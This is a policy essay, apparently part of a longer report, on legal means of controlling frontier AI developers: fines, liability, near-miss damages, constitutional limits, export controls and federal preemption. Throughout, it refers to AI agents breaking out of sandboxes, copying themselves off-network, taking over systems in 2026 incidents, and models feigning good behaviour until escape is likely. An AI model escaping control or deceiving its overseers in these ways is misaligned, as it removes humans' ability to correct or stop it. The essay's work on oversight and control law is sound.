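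The government could still reduce the damage by ordering cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would deny it the chips it needs to run thousands of copies. The Kill Switch Act would allow such an order only against a host that earned at least $500 million a year from the model, so it would not cover most hosts. The bill does require the Secretary, when updating the definitions each year, to consider how a developer makes its weights available. But a new definition cannot recall files that people have already downloaded, so for these models the decision that matters comes before publication.

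### Fines and what a company gains

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach.

Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The figure is unaudited and is revenue rather than profit.

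| Law or bill | Penalty | Compared with revenue of $178 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, most breaches | Up to $2 million a day | About 1% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | Up to $20 million a day | About 11% |
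| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a required safeguard and has a 20% chance of being caught. The fine has to exceed $250 million to deter it. The maximum fine under SB 53 gives an expected fine of $200,000, which is far too little unless the state can count many separate violations. Under the Kill Switch Act, a breach that lasted 100 days could cost the company $200 million, an expected fine of $40 million, which is slightly too little. The European maximum would be about $1.95 billion, an expected fine of $390 million, which should be enough.

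The calculation is different for a company that openly defies an emergency order. Detection is nearly certain, so the company only has to weigh the $20 million fine against the value of running the system for another day. For a system that barely qualifies under the Act, with revenue of $500 million a year, the fine is about 15 times the daily revenue, but a system that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns more than the fine each day. The penalty is therefore weakest against the companies with the most widely used models. Congress could correct this flaw by making the fine a percentage of revenue.

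Companies have other reasons to obey. The Kill Switch Act would let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce it, and a company that ignores a court faces contempt, for which judges can jail executives. Customers might also leave a supplier that openly defied the government. But a company that believes it is weeks from an overwhelming lead over its rivals may expect to gain far more than any of these fines would cost.

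In Becker's calculation, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine. Heavier fines can also make detection less likely because they give companies more reason to hide incidents. To limit this, the Kill Switch Act has the Secretary consider voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty.

### Prison and dissolution

Shareholders pay a company's fines, while the managers who took the risk may keep their bonuses. Criminal penalties punish those managers directly. According to MeriTalk, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Representative Ro Khanna has also called for criminal penalties for AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

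Long prison sentences may deter less than they seem to. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Most of that evidence concerns ordinary crime, and executives with lawyers may respond more to the written law. They also have more ways to avoid knowing what their engineers have found.

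The ban's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A company couldn't treat this penalty as a business expense, as it might a fine. But dissolution could leave the weights of dangerous models unguarded, because the company's security staff may leave once they know their jobs are ending. Liquidators also normally sell a company's assets to pay its creditors, and the most valuable asset might be the forbidden system. A court would have to place the weights and the machines under guard before announcing the dissolution.

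### Who pays when a model does harm

Liability makes a company pay its victims, even if no regulator foresaw the danger. Under negligence law, the company is liable if its carelessness caused the harm. American judges sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. If a monitoring program costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point, it prevents $50 million of harm on average, so leaving it out is negligent by this test. The victim has to identify the precaution and prove that it would have helped, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company and experts disagree about what works.

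Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune worked on a federal version of this duty of care in September 2026. Under their draft, the Commerce Secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would have let officials act on carelessness before anyone was hurt. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

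Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) that the choice of rule affects how much of an activity people undertake as well as how carefully they do it. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution faces no added liability when it goes from 1,000 agents to 10,000, but under strict liability it has to count the expected harm from the extra 9,000 as a cost.

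The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a strict-liability law for state legislatures. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury. A developer couldn't use a contract to make its customers cover its liability or to force victims into private arbitration. The institute's companion bill takes the more familiar approach of classifying frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would settle a question American courts have struggled with.

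The SAFE draft contains a liability rule for actions that a model takes without anyone intending them. This addresses the gap in computer-crime law, which may leave nobody to punish when an agent breaks into a computer system on its own. The rule is most useful if the victim doesn't also have to prove that the developer was careless. Otherwise, the developer can argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did, and that argument is more convincing when the developer understands its model poorly.

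Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 takes the opposite approach. It would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they published information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat, 2025). Supporters of such shields expect companies to disclose more when disclosure doesn't help people sue them. The drawback is that victims go unpaid and the company has less reason to fix what it discloses. Business opinion is divided. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants both liability rules and government power to halt catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

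### Harm that nobody can pay for

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $5 billion, because bankruptcy would cancel the rest. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would save society more than it cost, but the company would lose money by buying it. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

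In the extreme case of a takeover in which AI systems or a usurper controlled the courts, no victim could collect anything, so the expected payment would be zero. A larger fine, a stricter liability rule or a prison sentence would make no difference. Penalties therefore have to apply to something that happens while the courts still work.

Compulsory insurance is a partial answer. An insurer that has to pay for an accident will inspect the developer's precautions and charge more if they are poor, so the developer pays for its risk in advance. American nuclear law, which works roughly this way, requires each reactor operator to carry about $500 million in private cover, and the industry shares further losses through a fund that raises the total to around $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability, leaving Congress to decide what happens beyond that.

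Insurers price risks from records of past losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, hold less than $1 trillion in capital. They could cover a large cyberattack, but not a catastrophe that destroyed the institutions that would pay the claim. Compulsory insurance would make developers more careful about the accidents it covers, but it would protect against takeover only if the precautions that prevented those accidents also prevented takeover.

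### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil starts from that link in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. The company would then pay while it is still solvent and the courts still function. He would drop the proof of malice or recklessness that American law usually requires for punitive damages, and he would combine the rule with compulsory insurance.

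In simplified form,

punitive damages per case = expected harm that could never be compensated ÷ expected number of near misses that reach court.

Suppose a developer's work over a year carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss that nobody could compensate, and typically leads to five lawsuits over smaller escapes. The expected loss is $10 billion, so each lawsuit should cost the developer an extra $2 billion. The developer then expects to pay the full $10 billion, so it will pay for any precaution that reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

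The 1% chance is hard to estimate. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the right figure is $20 million per case. A jury would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ a hundredfold, and the developer would know more than any of them. Still, courts now leave this risk out of damages, in effect setting it at zero, and if the risk is real, even a cautious estimate would be more accurate.

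The proposal also needs a plaintiff. Hugging Face could have sued over the July break-in, but a victim that does business with the developer may prefer a quiet settlement. When agents took over OpenAI's own package store a few weeks earlier, there was no outside victim. A law could let the state bring such cases and keep the money. It would also have to deal with concealment, since a company that would owe $2 billion if it admitted an escape has a strong reason not to look for one. Near-miss damages therefore depend on inspectors who can read the logs.

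Near-miss damages would do nothing about dangers that give no warning, except perhaps by encouraging general precautions. A capable model with the goal of escaping might behave well until it could predict success with confidence, and a secret loyalty built into military drones might first become apparent during a coup. Such damages are better suited to clumsy agents that fail many times before one succeeds, as in the 2026 incidents.

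### Enforcement so far

Enforcement against frontier developers over these dangers is at an early stage. California's Attorney General is investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Only his office can seek penalties under SB 53, so victims and watchdog groups can't sue under that law if he decides not to. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The commission can act against companies that mislead the public, so its powers are most relevant to false claims about safety.

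In Europe, a case against a developer can begin with a request for documents. The European Commission can fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer, so it can penalise evasion before proving that a model is dangerous.

A full case could take about two years, judging by the Commission's record under another technology law. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year case.

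## What constitutional and administrative law allows

A developer that faces a ban, a fine or a shutdown order can ask a court to strike down the law behind it. Since most leading developers are American, the limits that matter most come from the US Constitution and the statutes that govern federal agencies. Mark and Scher examined how government approval of new models and secrecy rules for dangerous AI research would fare in court. They concluded that free-speech law is the main obstacle to secrecy rules and that slow agency procedure is the main obstacle to approval.

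### Secret research and the hydrogen bomb

A prior restraint is a government order against publishing something, as opposed to a penalty afterward. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and later judges have used his words as a test.

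The government passed that test in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private research. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication. About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled.

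Mark and Scher doubt that the government could easily defend a similar law for AI. The government knew what a nuclear bomb could do, but it had no comparable evidence about AI when they wrote in September 2025. The break-ins of 2026 provide only some of that evidence, because they show what agents can do when a company runs them without adequate controls. If a researcher published a method that halved the computation needed for training, other people would have to adopt it, build a dangerous model and lose control of it before anyone was harmed. A court would probably not call such damage direct or immediate.

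The First Amendment obstacle is fairly narrow, though. Frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret, so a secrecy law would mainly silence academics and companies that want to publish. The government can also demand secrecy from people who agree to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A cap on computation is easier to defend than a ban on describing an algorithm, because a training run isn't a publication. The ban on some AI research in MIRI's draft treaty is the proposal most at risk, since a treaty can't override the First Amendment.

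### Code, weights and licences

Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal court ruled that his source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but limited its ruling to code that people read and discuss, excluding the version that only a machine reads. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

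Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. They expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, but that is less certain. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

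If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a licensing law must meet the conditions of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The authority must decide quickly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of proof. The last condition conflicts with a safety-case system, which puts that burden on the developer.

The conflict disappears if a court considers the licence content-neutral, meaning that approval doesn't depend on what anyone wants to express. A test of whether an agent breaks out of its sandbox is probably neutral. A test of whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen concerns the content of its text, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. It could rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups,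 without requiring proof that they were about to attack. Mark and Scher think biological weapons fit this precedent better than loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative.

### Compelled disclosure and inspection

The First Amendment also limits what the government can force companies to say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services, but it has less power to make them express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and other disputed categories.

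An incident report is close to the factual end of this range, because it records what an agent did and when. A safety framework is more open to legal challenge, since a company could argue that the state is forcing it to give an opinion on whether AI might escape human control. Legislators can reduce the risk of such a challenge by asking for test results, security measures and incident dates, and by letting companies send their assessments to officials confidentially.

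Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. Officials normally need a warrant to enter a business, but the Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a car junkyard, set three conditions for using this exception. The government must have a substantial interest, it must need to inspect without a warrant, and the law must limit when, where and what officials search.

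In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four closely regulated industries (alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Judges might be equally reluctant to add AI, which has little history of regulation. Keeping an evaluator inside a company for a year is also hard to reconcile with the limits on an inspection's time and scope, although federal inspectors already spend every working day in slaughterhouses.

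Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring inspectors to get administrative warrants. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a judge can issue one without evidence of wrongdoing if the inspection follows a neutral plan. The judge doesn't have to tell the company beforehand, so inspections could still be a surprise, though getting the warrant would take inspectors a little time.

### Clear authority and slow rules

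A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and courts have become stricter about finding those powers in vague language. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal under the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

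Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can license frontier models under current law, and that a new statute would have to grant that power explicitly. The SAFE AI Act draft mostly meets this requirement, because it names the power to limit how fast a company's models improve. An agency that claimed the same power from a general duty to promote AI security would probably lose in court. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still let an agency define a term such as "loss of control" if the statute says so.

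Even with clear authority, issuing a rule takes a long time. Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for a second review. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments.

An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions also needs clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 with the final 60-day review. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a carefully targeted request might not need clearance.

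These delays are a weaker obstacle than the First Amendment because Congress can remove them by statute. It could exempt AI safety rules from White House review, the paperwork law and advance public comment. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a court allowed the aviation authorities to skip it for a 2003 ban on pilots' licences for people considered security risks. But judges read that exception narrowly, so an explicit exemption from Congress is safer.

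A rule issued before the agency takes comments is more likely to contain mistakes, since comments often reveal them. Courts also strike down rules that lack a reasoned explanation, under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Congress could let the agency put an urgent rule into force at once, take comments afterwards and publish a corrected version within six months.

### Hearings, fines and compensation

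Before the government takes away something valuable, it usually has to give the owner a hearing. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law under which the state suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident without first considering whether they might be at fault. An AI company could similarly argue that it is owed a hearing before the government takes away its licence to run its models.

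In an emergency, however, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court allowed this in a 1908 case about Chicago's seizure of spoiled poultry from a cold-storage company. The AI Kill Switch Act, which requires a company to obey an order before contesting it, is therefore defensible if the danger is urgent. It is harder to defend when the order is based on one of the bill's minor triggers, such as a model hiding a single harmless action.

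Fines may require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose penalties for fraud through its own judges. Lawyers still dispute how far this applies to safety rules with no counterpart in older law, but a statute that requires regulators to seek large fines in federal court would avoid the dispute.

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A company that had spent $1 billion training a model might demand compensation if officials banned the model. Old cases suggest it would usually get nothing. Kansas owed a brewer no compensation when the state's ban on alcohol made his brewery nearly worthless (*Mugler v. Kansas*, 1887), and Virginia could order owners to cut down diseased cedars that threatened nearby apple orchards without paying for the value of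 the trees (*Miller v. Schoene*, 1928).

The company's claim would be much stronger if the government kept the model and used it. The company would also have a claim if officials promised to keep its trade secrets confidential and then disclosed them, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

### Regulators whom the president can dismiss

For 90 years, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason. The Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling probably extends to other commissions that make binding rules for private parties, judge cases against them or sue them. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection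 for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still make a regulator harder to misuse through the regulator's voting rules. For example, a commission might have three members from the president's party and two from the other, and need four votes to block a model. A president who wanted to punish a disobedient company would then need at least one vote from the other party. He could dismiss both opposing members, but the remaining three would be too few to block a model.

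Requiring four votes to stop a model protects companies from an order that singles them out, but dismissing two people would then leave nobody able to stop a dangerous model. If every release required four votes, the same dismissals would stop all releases. As a backup, the law could let a court halt a model at the request of a state attorney general.

Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports that the majority also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". An office that answers to Congress could probably gather information from developers for legislators and publish it. It couldn't order a company to shut down a model, because enforcing a law against a private party is executive power.

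### What existing statutes permit

In June 2026, the government relied on existing powers to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

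The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without a public rule. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses in a limited group of countries.

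Export law clearly covers model weights that leave the country, but it is doubtful whether it covers people who only send questions to a model. Commerce Department rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the weights or source code, and that the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But its rules don't count releasing machine-readable code to a foreigner as this kind of export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

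Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because export controls had not traditionally covered remote use. A lawsuit filed on 23 June objected on the same ground, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. In July, a senior official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

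| Statute | What it permits | Why it fits domestic AI work poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Licences for sending technology abroad or releasing it to foreigners | American staff can keep training and using a model |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Blocking transactions that involve a foreign interest during a declared emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad, and "informational materials" are exempt |
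| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first, preventing hoarding and demanding information from companies | Congress wrote it mainly to secure supplies, not to stop a product |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing or taking over wire communications facilities in a war or threat of war | Nobody has tested whether it covers an AI data centre |

A president can't easily stretch these powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In February 2026, the Court ruled that IEEPA did not let President Trump impose tariffs.

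If an American company's AI agents began to escape today, officials could demand information and perhaps cut off foreign users, but they would struggle to find a statute that let them stop the company's American engineers from running the model. The company might obey anyway, as Anthropic did. If it refused, it would have a reasonable chance of winning in court, and the agents would have more time to spread.

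### One national rule or fifty

States face fewer doubts about their authority because they don't need a specific grant of power from Congress, although the Constitution lets Congress override their laws. The president can't override them alone, but Trump has tried to discourage state laws. In December 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

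The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The draft defined development broadly, to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after the same three years unless Congress renewed them.

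In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects judges to look at what a state law does, not how its drafters labelled it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on meat sales because it effectively gave orders to slaughterhouses, which federal law regulated. On this reading, the freeze would displace the catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also displace a Texas ban on developing AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps rules that protect children from chatbots.

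The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, was narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for people who use AI, and decide what AI their own agencies buy. But the section would probably stop California from extending its incident reporting rules to cases like the Hugging Face attack, a change that even OpenAI has asked the state to make.

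On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Courts would then have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires a report within 72 hours of any escape, while a state requires one within 24 hours but only if somebody is hurt. The state law requires faster reports but covers fewer escapes. Congress could avoid the comparison by letting both duties apply unless a company can't obey both.

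Companies want a single rule because different definitions and deadlines cost money and sometimes conflict. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, on its own assumptions, and the figure covers AI laws of every kind. The handful of companies that train frontier models probably face little extra cost from three state laws based on the same template.

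A better argument for federal law, from Bullock, is that states lack the staff and expertise to run a complicated audit system. Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditing has few, and the law doesn't explicitly let an agency write them. Federal officials could license auditors, set minimum standards and use classified information. Bullock still considers the June draft harmful overall because of the state laws it would prevent.

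The case for letting states experiment is that they have acted while Congress has not. Bullock notes that the June draft copied parts of its transparency rules almost word for word from California. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes the objection of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". During a three-year freeze, time horizons would grow 512-fold if they doubled every four months, or about 48-fold if they doubled every 196 days.

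States are open to federal pressure too. Fiefia's own bill on frontier AI died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But a president can't dismiss a state's attorney general, and that independence matters more after *Slaughter*, particularly against a takeover that involves the president himself. A federal minimum would preserve that independence and still let Congress build the expertise that states lack.

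The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and leaves little room for stricter national laws on the same matters. It expressly gives the Commission power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and update some thresholds, so there is less doubt about the Commission's authority than about an American agency's. Companies can still ask the EU's courts to review whether a measure is proportionate. A larger limit on the EU's power is that its treaties leave national security to member states, whereas national security is often the US government's strongest argument in court.

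### Drafting for judicial review

A statute could let an official order a 72-hour halt that only a judge could extend. It should name what the official may stop, such as training, internal use or public access, because a phrase like "take appropriate measures" would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. Congress should also set out findings, including what AI agents did in the 2026 break-ins, because judges give more weight to a danger that legislators have documented.

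The trigger for agency action should describe conduct or a measured ability. An official would find it harder to use "the model has copied itself outside the developer's network" as a pretext than "the model threatens national security", and the first trigger doesn't depend on what the model writes about politics. A narrow list of triggers will miss some dangers, so Congress could let the agency add to it through a fast public rulemaking, and require a judge's approval before the agency acts on a danger not yet listed.

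The official should give written reasons with the order, stating the evidence and why a milder step would not be enough. The first version could be a page or two, with a fuller explanation within five days. These reasons let a court check the decision quickly. They also help the government answer a claim of unequal treatment, which a company can win if officials had no rational basis for singling it out.

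The judge should have access to classified evidence and hear the company before the 72 hours end, and the government should have to justify any extension. The statute should also say that each part can stand alone, so that inspections and incident reports continue even if a court strikes down the power to halt a model.
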